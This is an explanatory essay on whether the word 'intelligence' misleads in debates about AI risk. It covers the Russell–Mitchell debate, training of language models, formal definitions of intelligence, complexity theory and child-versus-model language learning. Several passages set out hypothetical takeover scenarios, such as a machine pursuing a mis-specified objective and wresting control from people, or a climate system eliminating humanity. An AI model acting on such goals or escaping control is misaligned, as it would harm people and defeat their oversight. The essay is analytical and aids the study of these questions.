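# Human intelligence, machine learning and AI risk: whether the word "intelligence" misleads

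## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) usually refers to computer systems that do tasks for which people need thought, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or writing a program. Most of the systems in the news today are learned systems, which are programs whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers adjusted during training rather than from hand-written rules. Some researchers warn that future learned systems could escape human control, and they usually explain the danger by comparing the machines' intelligence with that of human beings. Critics answer that brains and learned systems work so differently that using the same word for both misleads people. Others think intelligence is the same phenomenon in both, or use the word only for what a system achieves, regardless of how it does so.

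### An exchange between Russell and Mitchell

In February 2021, two computer scientists debated whether the quest for "true AI" is an existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival or its whole future. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that it is, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued that it is not. Their debate was an episode of the Canadian Munk Debates podcast, *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*.

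Much of the debate was about the word "intelligence". According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, an essay that a listener wrote later that year, Mitchell considered a machine that uses up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task. She said it would be a mistake to call such a machine superhumanly intelligent, because it would lack common sense that even humans have. Russell replied that a powerful system could have harmful goals as well as beneficial ones. (Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.) He added that it is very hard to write down what people value as a single objective fixed in advance.

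Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. This is instrumental intelligence, a skill at finding means to given goals, and a machine could have a great deal of it and still have a dreadful goal. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, discussed Russell's example of a climate-control system that is told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell objected that human intelligence is a tightly integrated whole that includes emotions, desires and a sense of self. Mitchell expected a machine with general intelligence to be similar, with "common sense, values and social judgment" tempering its pursuit of any objective, but admitted to having no proof of this.

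The dispute between Russell and Mitchell seems to be only partly about the word "intelligence". The listener's essay concludes that they had no real disagreement about powerful machines, because Russell used the word for systems that can flexibly influence the future and Mitchell used it for something closer to being friendly or helpful. If that were the whole dispute, Russell could give up the word and ask about powerful systems that behave badly. But Mitchell also predicted that no system could become competent across the board without acquiring common sense and values on the way. Changing the vocabulary doesn't settle whether that prediction is correct, and if it is, much of the danger Russell describes disappears. A reader's comment beneath the essay points out a weakness in the prediction. A capable system may well be able to tell what people say from what they mean, yet never apply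 that understanding to its own trained goals, just as a grown child can know exactly what its parents hoped it would want and still want something else.

### Three claims that people run together

Russell argues that people may one day build machines that are better than people at achieving objectives in nearly every domain. Nobody knows how to specify human preferences completely and correctly, he says, so such a machine will probably pursue an objective that differs from what people want. He concludes that a machine that pursues the wrong objective more competently than people can oppose it may take control from them permanently.

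Replies to arguments about AI risk often start from the claim that people and learned systems differ in mechanism, meaning the internal process that produces behaviour. They infer that the word "intelligence" misleads, and from this that the arguments are unsound. One could also draw the opposite conclusion, that the arguments are stronger than they look because the machines are so unlike people. Each of these inferences needs a further premise, which writers seldom state.

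A difference in mechanism makes a word misleading only if people who hear the word infer a likeness that isn't there. *Conjoined Twins*, a column on the history of computing in Communications of the ACM, describes how the mathematician John von Neumann borrowed the word "memory" from biology in 1945 for the storage unit of a planned computer. The borrowing was jarring then, but nobody finds it odd now. A computer's memory works nothing like a person's, yet hardly anyone expects it to fade or to embellish. Whether a word misleads therefore depends on what listeners infer from it, which evidence about neurons can't establish. A word can also mislead when the mechanisms are the same. Russell and Mitchell could have talked past each other about a human being, such as a brilliant general with no feeling for anyone.

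A misleading word makes an argument unsound only if the argument depends on that word, so that some part of it fails when a plainer term is substituted. Russell states the danger in two ways in one essay. In the first, intelligence gives human beings power over other species, and machines with more intelligence would be more powerful than human beings. In the second, which leaves the word out, catastrophe requires only "a highly competent machine" and people who cannot specify their preferences properly. An objection to the word "intelligence" applies to the first version but may not affect the second. An argument can also fail for reasons unrelated to vocabulary. Mitchell told the podcast audience that superintelligence was no short-term risk because researchers were "far from reaching that stage", according to the Computing Community Consortium, on whose council Mitchell sat. Whether that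 forecast is true does not depend on what superintelligence is called.

Some people avoid the word "intelligence" and argue directly from how a machine works to how dangerous it is. Whether a mechanism unlike ours makes a machine more or less dangerous depends on a premise they leave out, about which features of the human mechanism matter for safety and which matter for competence. Mitchell's 2019 reassurance relies on how competence and values are connected in human minds. The less a machine resembles a human mind inside, the less the human case shows about whether competence brings values with it, so an alien mechanism could make the danger greater. It could also make the danger smaller, if it caused the machine to fail in unfamiliar situations where a person would cope.

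### How training produces a learned system

The present dispute is mostly about large language models, the machine-learning systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, which carries out a very long sequence of arithmetical operations. It takes in text, coded as numbers, and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs are its *weights*. A large model has billions of weights, which are random before training. Programmers write the code that does the arithmetic but do not choose the weights.

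Training picks them, with the help of a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model has predicted. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, the loss for that word is −ln *p*. Suppose that the training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". A model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2 has a loss of about 1.61 at that point, and a model that gave it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. For each weight *w*, the training program works out how the loss *L* would change if the weight went up very slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

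*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The number η sets the size of the step.

*Pretraining* repeats this over an enormous body of text. Nobody enters the fact about Paris, but weights that somehow capture it predict the text better, so training moves towards them. Russell remarked in 2022 that language systems got through thousands of times more text in a few days than any human has ever read, but that their understanding was still brittle and often "parrot-like". Since then, an AI system has solved the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. In a podcast conversation that covered this result, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell said that she "never would've dreamed" that training on human language and images could lead so far.

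A model fresh from pretraining continues a text, and does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore add *reinforcement learning*. The model now produces whole answers or series of actions, and each attempt earns a score, the reward. The reward may come from a program that checks a calculation or tests a piece of code, or from a second model that has learned which answers human raters prefer. Training shifts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more probable. In the general form of the method, the system learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected value of

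*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

as large as possible. Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The finished weights do nothing until somebody runs them. One pass through the network produces probabilities for the next word; a surrounding program selects a word, adds it to the text and runs the network again. To turn the model into an *agent*, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, developers set up the program to treat some of the model's output as commands to tools. When the model writes a request to search the web or run other software, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, sometimes for hours. The weights normally stay the same throughout, and only the text given to the model changes.

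The "objective" in Russell's argument has no single counterpart in a language model. On the podcast, according to the Computing Community Consortium, Russell compared present practice to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and gave the example of a system whose one fixed objective is to maximise clicks on a web page. The Midas story illustrates a badly chosen reward well. But in a language model, developers choose the loss and the reward, a user writes the instruction, and the trained weights may steer behaviour towards something that matches none of these exactly.

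### The difference view and the continuum view

The dispute is over whether these procedures produce anything like human thought. According to the *difference view*, human cognition and machine learning differ so much in mechanism that nobody should apply the word "intelligence" to both without a warning. Mitchell, who holds this view today, said in the conversation with Quanta Magazine recorded in July 2026 that the way these systems learn and reason is "really different from the way humans do it". Mitchell also took up the common description of AI as an alien kind of intelligence, in which "alien" serves as the warning.

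Mitchell does not deny what the systems can do, and was willing to call it creative when a model successfully combines two unexpected ideas. The worry is about what people infer when a system succeeds. One AI system seemed very good at reasoning about the diagrams in scientific papers, but a control experiment showed that it could still answer the questions without the diagrams, because the wording of the questions correlated with the correct answers. A person with the same score would almost certainly have used the diagrams.

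In the same conversation, though, Mitchell says that nobody has quite worked out how to study the insides of these models. This is a difficulty for the position. Since researchers mostly still cannot observe the process directly, the claim that the mechanism is alien must rest largely on how engineers build the models and on the odd ways they fail.

On the *continuum view*, human and machine cognition are variants of one phenomenon and differ in degree or arrangement. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, argues in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?* that the two are "fundamentally the same", with limited differences that come from what each is physically made of. He was commenting on interviews with five experts, most of whom took the opposite view. One of them, the linguist Emily Bender, located the difference in the human ability to attach meaning to words. Downes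 suspects that the experts cannot say what makes the difference, and asks how human beings attach meaning to words. This is a fair challenge, but it also weakens his own view, because if nobody knows how people do it, nobody can say that machines do it the same way.

Evidence may not settle the whole dispute. In the handbook chapter *AI*, Segessenmann and Stadelmann (2026) surveyed current definitions of artificial intelligence and found little agreement. They attributed the divergence more to philosophical presuppositions than to disagreement about facts. That explanation is plausible for the definitions but less so for the question of mechanism, which experiments can inform.

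### Where the name came from

The name "artificial intelligence" is older than any of these systems. McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues used it in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August 1955, which planned a two-month summer study by ten men at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The proposal rests on the conjecture that one can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Its topics included how to program a computer to use language, how a network of artificial neurons might form concepts, self-improving machines, and the role of randomness in creativity.

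Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term was marketing from this first use. In Bender's account, the proposers needed a single name for a mix of problems, one that would appeal to a funder and distance them from cybernetics, the neighbouring study of control and feedback led by the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

John McCarthy, who chose the name, left two recollections that partly support this. In a book review, *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he invented the term partly to escape association with cybernetics, so that he would not have to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. He also remembered wanting to be open about the aim. He and the mathematician Claude Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume that Shannon insisted on giving a modest title, *Automata Studies*, and McCarthy found many of the contributions pedestrian.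 For the summer project, he recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), "I wanted to nail the flag to the mast." The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, half of what the group had requested. McCarthy recorded these memories decades later and warned that he had not checked them against documents. According to the historical column in Communications of the ACM, which is closer to Bender's view, AI "began as a brand" that researchers at a few elite institutions used to tie their work to lofty goals and win support for it.

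McCarthy also wrote in his review that the proposers were not considering human behaviour "except as a clue to possible effective ways of doing tasks". If so, he did not mean the term he coined, "artificial intelligence", to imply that machines would work as people do. Listeners may still take it that way, and the name may turn out to be apt even though it began as salesmanship.

Bender's second complaint, which does not depend on anyone's motives in 1955, is that the label suggests a single thing that can do everything it covers. Bender points out that protein-structure prediction, chess, machine translation and face matching are done by separate, purpose-built systems. This is true of chess programs and protein models, but less true of large language models, since a single model can now translate, write code and work on open problems in mathematics. Bender also observes that the proposers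 avoided having to define "learning" or "intelligence" by calling their central idea a conjecture, and that discussions of AI without a working definition still risk incoherence.

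## Definitions of intelligence used for machines

Many discussions of AI don't define intelligence, as Bender rightly says, although two computer scientists had collected about 70 definitions by 2007. The definitions that matter most for machines equate intelligence with success at achieving goals in many environments, efficiency in learning new skills, or "prediction and steering".

### Achieving goals in many environments

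Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed their collection into one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The symbols have the following meanings:

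- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability to each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The goal is part of μ, since μ determines what earns a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on some chosen computer, the *reference machine*. Mathematicians call this length Kolmogorov complexity.
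- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π), the weighted total, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

One of their examples is a game in which an agent guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best agent always guesses one head and wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a better agent will discover this after some rounds and change its guess. The agent's rule for guessing is π, and the rule for tossing the coins and paying out is μ.

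There are infinitely many environments, so the formula cannot give them all the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that anyone who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 relies on this principle. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58.

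The formula ignores how an agent works. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table, and argued that such a machine would have no real intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that they do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. They also leave out how much computation the agent uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. Speed of learning does count, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards while it is learning.

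Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter therefore present Υ as a definition rather than a test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to get closer to a test but acknowledged that building one is not straightforward.

### How the ranking depends on the weights

Suppose that only two environments count, a maze and a card game. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, while agent B earns 0.3 and 0.8. If the shortest program for the maze has one bit and the shortest program for the card game has three, the weights are 1/2 and 1/8:

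- A: 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.475
- B: 1/2 × 0.3 + 1/8 × 0.8 = 0.25

Now swap the weights:

- A: 1/8 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.2125
- B: 1/8 × 0.3 + 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.4375

B is now the more intelligent agent, although neither agent behaves differently. Changing the reference machine can have this effect because a computer with built-in commands for card games can describe a card game with a shorter program. For many purposes mathematicians can ignore such a change, since it alters K by no more than a fixed number of bits. But K is an exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula, so a difference of two bits multiplies or divides a weight by four, which was enough to reverse the ranking here. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple.

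Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of reference machine can greatly change an agent's score. For any policy that a computer can carry out, even "do nothing", there is an environment that gives normal rewards as long as the agent follows the policy, and none ever again once the agent departs from it. On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment has a very short program and gets nearly all the weight, so the do-nothing agent scores as close to the maximum as one likes. The choice of machine can also lower a score. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that is far beyond any real computer, has the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which AIXI's first move loses all reward and any other first move brings the full amount. If that environment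 has nearly all the weight, AIXI scores almost zero.

Leike and Hutter also ruled out a definition that doesn't weight environments, under which one agent is more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. They showed that whenever one agent does better than another in some environment, the other does better in a different environment, so no agent can meet this standard.

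They call the reference machines in their proofs unnatural, and nobody would choose to measure intelligence with a computer designed to reward idleness. However, nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness. One could require that a short program on some standard machine can simulate the reference machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It endorses the link between intelligence and performance in decision making, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. So the mathematics alone does not determine which of two agents is more intelligent. Someone must first decide which environments count, and one agent may well be better than another in all of those.

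### Efficiency in acquiring new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, calls the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective" and recommends tasks that matter to human beings. He also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about what to measure, because he thinks developers can raise a system's skill at a given task as far as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within a few days of the public getting access to it, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably beat it.

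Chollet distinguishes intelligence, which is a process, from skill, which is its product. People have to learn chess, so a person's skill at it is good evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill is not, because its makers may have used a shortcut that is useless for anything else. Chollet calls the finished product a "skill program" and compares a hand-written one to the ink and paper of a written proof, because the intelligence was in whoever produced it. With a neural network, the training procedure is the part that might be intelligent, and the trained network, once its weights are fixed, is the skill program.

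In outline, each task contributes the following amount to a system's score:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over the chosen tasks and over the courses of training that could bring the system to the required skill. *Priors* are the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system contains before training. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives during training, measured on the same scale. *Generalisation difficulty*, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the solution that would still be missing if one had the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training situations perfectly. If that program also passes the test, the difficulty is zero, and so is the task's contribution.

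Two learners might reach the same skill, 0.8, at a task with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, both starting with priors of 0.1. If one needs 0.3 of experience, its score is 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1. If the other needs 0.7, its score is 0.5. Legg and Hutter's measure would also give the quicker learner a higher score, but it would not lower a system's score for what was built in from the start.

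Chollet's formula also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly either. As a practical substitute, he made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out each puzzle's rule from about three worked examples and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that Chollet believes people have from birth or nearly so, such as counting and the persistence of objects. He kept 200 of them private so that developers could not prepare for them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could use, and he does not present his as the one true definition.

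### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. In an online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they define intelligence by the work it does, much as one might define an engine as anything that turns other energy into motion. That work consists of prediction, which means anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which means choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome.

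Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there is roughly only one good way to score predictions. Suppose the sky will be blue with probability 0.8 and grey otherwise, and a forecaster's score is the probability it gave to the colour that appears. An honest forecast of 80 per cent blue and 20 per cent grey scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (They give 0.64, which leaves out the last term.) A forecast of 100 per cent blue scores 0.8 on average, so this rule rewards false certainty.

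A logarithmic rule removes the incentive. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, the expected score is

*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

The slope of this expression with respect to *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). It is zero only when *q* = *p*, where the score is highest. The honest forecast now scores about −0.50, and a forecast of 90 per cent scores −0.54. A forecast of 100 per cent has an expected score of minus infinity, because the sky is sometimes grey.

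Other rules also reward honesty, but only the logarithmic rule gives the same total score however the questions are divided. A forecaster who gives blue a probability of 0.8, and dry ground a probability of 0.5 if the sky is blue, gives "blue and dry" a probability of 0.4. The logarithm of 0.4 is the sum of the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.5, so the score is the same whether one asks one question or two. Developers use this rule to train language models, with −ln *p* as the loss.

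Two good predictors with the same information will tend to agree, because there is only one reality to predict, but two good steerers may pursue different outcomes, as skilled generals on opposite sides of a war do. Yudkowsky and Soares support this with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that any agent that prefers some outcomes to others either wastes opportunities by its own standards or acts as if it had probabilities for what will happen and a *utility function*, which assigns a numerical value to each outcome. Observation can show that the probabilities are wrong, but the theorem does not restrict the utility function. They conclude that further training will make a system's predictions more accurate without making it steer towards what people want.

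The logarithmic rule scores the answers objectively, but somebody still has to choose the questions. A forecaster who is good on weather and bad on share prices may rank above or below a rival depending on how many questions there are of each kind, which is the problem of weights again. A definition that leaves the goal open cannot refute Mitchell's prediction that broad competence brings values with it, because a parameter that is free in a theorem may not be free in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves do not think the two kinds of work can be neatly separated in a real system, since good prediction often requires planning, for example to design an experiment.

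### Four test cases

The definitions disagree about ordinary cases. The table gives a rough verdict on each case, including an expert who can no longer form new memories.

| | Goals in many environments | Efficiency in acquiring skills | Prediction and steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess engine | Very low | None in the finished engine | Superb steering, but only on a chessboard |
| Stock market | Unclear, since nobody has specified its rewards | Unclear, since the traders bring most of the knowledge | Very good prediction of prices, no obvious steering |
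| Fast-learning child | Fairly high, given time to learn | High | Modest so far |
| Expert without new memories | High where old knowledge is enough, low elsewhere | Low | High within the field |

Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a trivial program that keeps a table of which action has worked after which observation, because the trivial program gains a little almost everywhere and Deep Blue gains only at chess. Their measure penalises a lack of generality, which some writers would measure instead of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares readily say that Stockfish, a current chess engine, steers chessboards better than any human.

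Yudkowsky and Soares also count the stock market as a narrow kind of intelligence. Today's share price is a good guide to tomorrow's, and anyone who could regularly make much better predictions could become enormously rich. Chollet observes that markets fit the usual definitions of intelligence, and that the only reason people don't call them intelligent is that they aren't human-like enough. If he is right, human likeness is already part of the word's everyday meaning, and these definitions try to remove it.

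The examples of the child and the expert show the difference between learning and doing, a distinction the engineer Eric Drexler also insists on. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that people more often call children gifted for learning fast than for being "walking encyclopedias". Chollet's definition fits that usage well but fits the expert badly. A doctor who could form no new memories might still work out, within one consultation, what is wrong with a patient whose combination of symptoms she has never seen. In Chollet's terms she would resemble a skill program, which may have a working memory and cope with new situations within its task, but most people would surely still call her intelligent. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) contains a similar suggestion that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but that the everyday notion probably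 covers more.

A language model in use, with its weights fixed, is in some ways like this doctor. Two people who agree on every fact about such a model may still disagree about whether it is intelligent if one is thinking of learning and the other of performance.

Some of the definitions also fit the difference view better than others. Block's enormous table could score very high on Legg and Hutter's measure, and would do well at prediction and steering. It would score close to zero on Chollet's measure, because all its answers were built in from the start. If a model does well only because it has absorbed more text than anyone could read, as some critics say, that counts against its efficiency as a learner but not against its ability to achieve goals, predict and steer.

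### Hardness as a substitute for intelligence

Keith Adams, who helped start the AI laboratory FAIR in 2013, would set all of this aside. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that mathematics and computer science have no concept of intelligence that would let one prove theorems about it, calculate its limits or test whether a system has it. He says abbreviations such as AGI (artificial general intelligence) only sound technical. He thinks fears about superintelligence rest on intuitions about being "smart", and that people who demand extreme measures, such as a ban on whole branches of research, should have a firmer basis for them.

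Adams draws on computational complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. The theory covers every possible algorithm, so its limits apply to a superhuman machine as well as to people. One of Adams's examples, finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, belongs to a large group of problems called NP-complete, for which nobody knows an efficient method. Cryptographers build codes that an attacker can break only by solving a hard problem. Adams proposes putting similar obstacles around AI, and expects hard problems in the natural world to limit AI systems even if nobody adds such obstacles.

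Legg and Hutter's formula is a technical concept of intelligence with a definite maximum, and Leike and Hutter proved theorems about it. The claim that no such concept exists is therefore wrong as stated. But Adams has a point about how people use the word. Researchers have several conflicting formal definitions, nobody can compute the scores exactly, and most warnings about AI use none of these definitions.

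Hardness is also less settled than Adams suggests, because many claims about it are conjectures. Adams concedes this for the most famous one, that P differs from NP, but adds that all serious researchers believe it. (P is the class of problems that computers can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose solutions they can check efficiently.) Until October 2026, specialists had similar confidence in two other conjectures. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two of *n* points in a network, and the classical methods take about *n*³ steps. After decades of failing to lower either exponent, researchers hypothesized that it was impossible, and inferred from this that many other problems were hard too.

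Both hypotheses are false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, presented algorithms that take about *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the central algorithm and verified the main results with Lean, a program that checks proofs. The algorithm multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers but computes only a chosen part of the result, skipping every branch of the calculation which that part does not need. Researchers had earlier proved that a fast method for this kind of task would yield fast methods for 3SUM and shortest paths, and had taken that as evidence that the task was hard. Through the same proofs, the new algorithm yielded many others. In November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, gave a simpler method for 3SUM and refuted the corresponding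 hypothesis for sums of any odd number of terms from five up.

In fairness to Adams, the exponents fell only slightly. For a billion numbers, *n*² is larger than *n*^1.9992 by a factor of about 1.017, and the new algorithms have such enormous fixed overhead that they may have no practical use in their present form. Both problems were already in P, so the result doesn't affect the question of whether P equals NP. It also doesn't refute the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about one of the NP-complete problems that Adams lists, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams give reasons to think that refuting it would take different techniques. They also regard the refutation as a success for their field, since the hypotheses "were made to be tested". A refutable hypothesis is a good example of the precision that Adams wants, but formal work on intelligence has had similar results, as when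 Leike and Hutter undermined earlier claims that AIXI was optimal.

Conjectures about hardness, even if all of them were true, would not settle how dangerous a machine could be. NP-completeness concerns methods that solve every case of a problem exactly, as the cases grow without limit. People rarely need such methods. A delivery firm with thousands of stops, for example, settles for a good route because it cannot expect to find the perfect one. Hard problems limit both people and machines, and Russell's argument requires only that a machine achieve its objectives better than the people who try to stop it.

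## How people and models acquire their abilities

Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't depend on how a system acquired its abilities, but the difference view relies heavily on this. A language model needs far more text than a child does, and brains probably don't learn by the same rule as these models. People also keep learning throughout life, while a model's weights usually stay fixed after training. Human goals come from having a body and a social life. On the continuum view, these are differences of degree or results of current engineering.

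### How much language each learner gets

By the start of adolescence, a child in the United States has heard fewer than 100 million words, according to *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), more than 100,000 times as much language.

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank estimated how many words people hear and read. A child who grows up with little speech may hear only six million words by the age of five, while one who hears a lot gets about a million a month, or 60 million by the same age. A 20-year-old who has spent much of the past 10 to 15 years reading two or three books a week could have reached 400 million. Frank concluded that models receive 1,000 to 100,000 times as much language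 as people. Even a child who has heard only six million words can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

The gap exists partly because the model has more to learn. Llama 3's training text covers dozens of languages, and 17 per cent of it is computer code. Frank also suspects that the usual tests exaggerate the gap, since researchers give models complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of help. But he expects a gap to remain under fairer tests, because human adults pass most of the tests given to models after hearing a tiny fraction of the language that models are trained on.

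A common reply is that word counts leave out most of what a child takes in, because children also see and touch the things people around them are talking about. Researchers at New York University tested how much this helps, using video from a camera that a baby called Sam wore on his head. They trained a neural network on about 60 hours of video, roughly 1 per cent of Sam's waking hours, to match what the camera showed with the words adults were saying at the time. *How do babies learn words?* (2024) in Science News reports that the network learned some of the words. Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that today's models don't need as much input as they are getting.

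The psychologist Alison Gopnik called the study "fascinating and very clever" in an email to The Irish Times (2024), but pointed out that babies get their data by exploring and by dealing with other people. The network may have benefited from these abilities without having them. Sam decided where to look, and his parents presumably talked about what he was looking at, so much of the matching of words to things was already done in the recordings. Vision can't fully explain the gap either, since children born blind also learn to speak fluently.

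Another reply is that evolution gave children a head start. Some psychologists think that infants are born with basic knowledge of objects and other people, and others think that the layout of the brain makes such knowledge quick to acquire. But the human genome is too small to contain anything like a finished set of trained weights. Its roughly three billion letters would fit into 750 megabytes, while the weights of the largest Llama 3 model take up about 800 gigabytes. The genome could still specify a good layout and good rules for learning. Chollet's formula counts whatever the genome specifies as priors, so if evolution contributed a lot, children are less efficient learners than their word counts suggest.

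### The BabyLM challenge

Researchers can test part of this by training models on as much language as a child gets. Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited teams to do this with at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard text collection for 2025, which mixes transcripts of speech to children with children's stories, film subtitles, adult conversation and simple encyclopedia articles. Teams can use any network design and bring their own text. In the first two rounds they could also train on the text as many times as they liked, but since 2025 the limit has been about ten passes, because dozens or hundreds of repetitions would not resemble childhood. The 2026 challenge added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, described in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*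 (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026).

The main test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared results from several rounds and related studies. The best model scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. A single human judge scores close to 90 per cent. In the 2025 round, some small models did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

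Models did much worse on constructions that children seldom hear. To turn "The dog can bark" into a question, one could move the first auxiliary verb to the front: "Can the dog bark?" But the same rule wrongly turns "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The correct rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which requires some grasp of how the sentence is built. According to Bazin and colleagues, models trained on up to 100 million words hardly beat chance at forming questions, whatever kind of text they learned from. By the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do.

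The linguist Noam Chomsky uses such examples to argue that children must be born with knowledge specific to language, because what they hear fits many possible grammars. Wilcox and colleagues think a model without such knowledge could refute this argument by learning the right rules from text with about as many words as a child hears. They regard the first BabyLM round as evidence that models can learn robust generalisations from that much data, though not yet in the way humans do. Bazin and colleagues reply that current models haven't refuted Chomsky, but that the models' failures don't prove him right either. The scores support this more cautious reading, especially as the models could go over every sentence several times.

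Knowledge of the world seems to need more text than grammar does. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained models on transcripts of what young children in 20 families heard while wearing cameras. A small GPT-2 model got 55 per cent of grammar items right on average when it learned from one family, and 67 per cent when it learned from all 20. On basic facts about physical and social situations, it stayed at chance, 50 per cent. The transcripts contained only 2.8 million tokens in all, far less than one child hears, so this failure is only weak evidence of what a whole childhood of speech could teach. The probability that a model gave to a word was also related to the age at which children learn it.

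Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on speech to children did no better overall than models trained on Wikipedia, although there is evidence that such speech matters a great deal to children learning English. They infer that infants and language models process language differently. This is plausible, but the evidence about children is mixed, because Tsimane adults in Bolivia rarely speak directly to young children, who still learn to talk.

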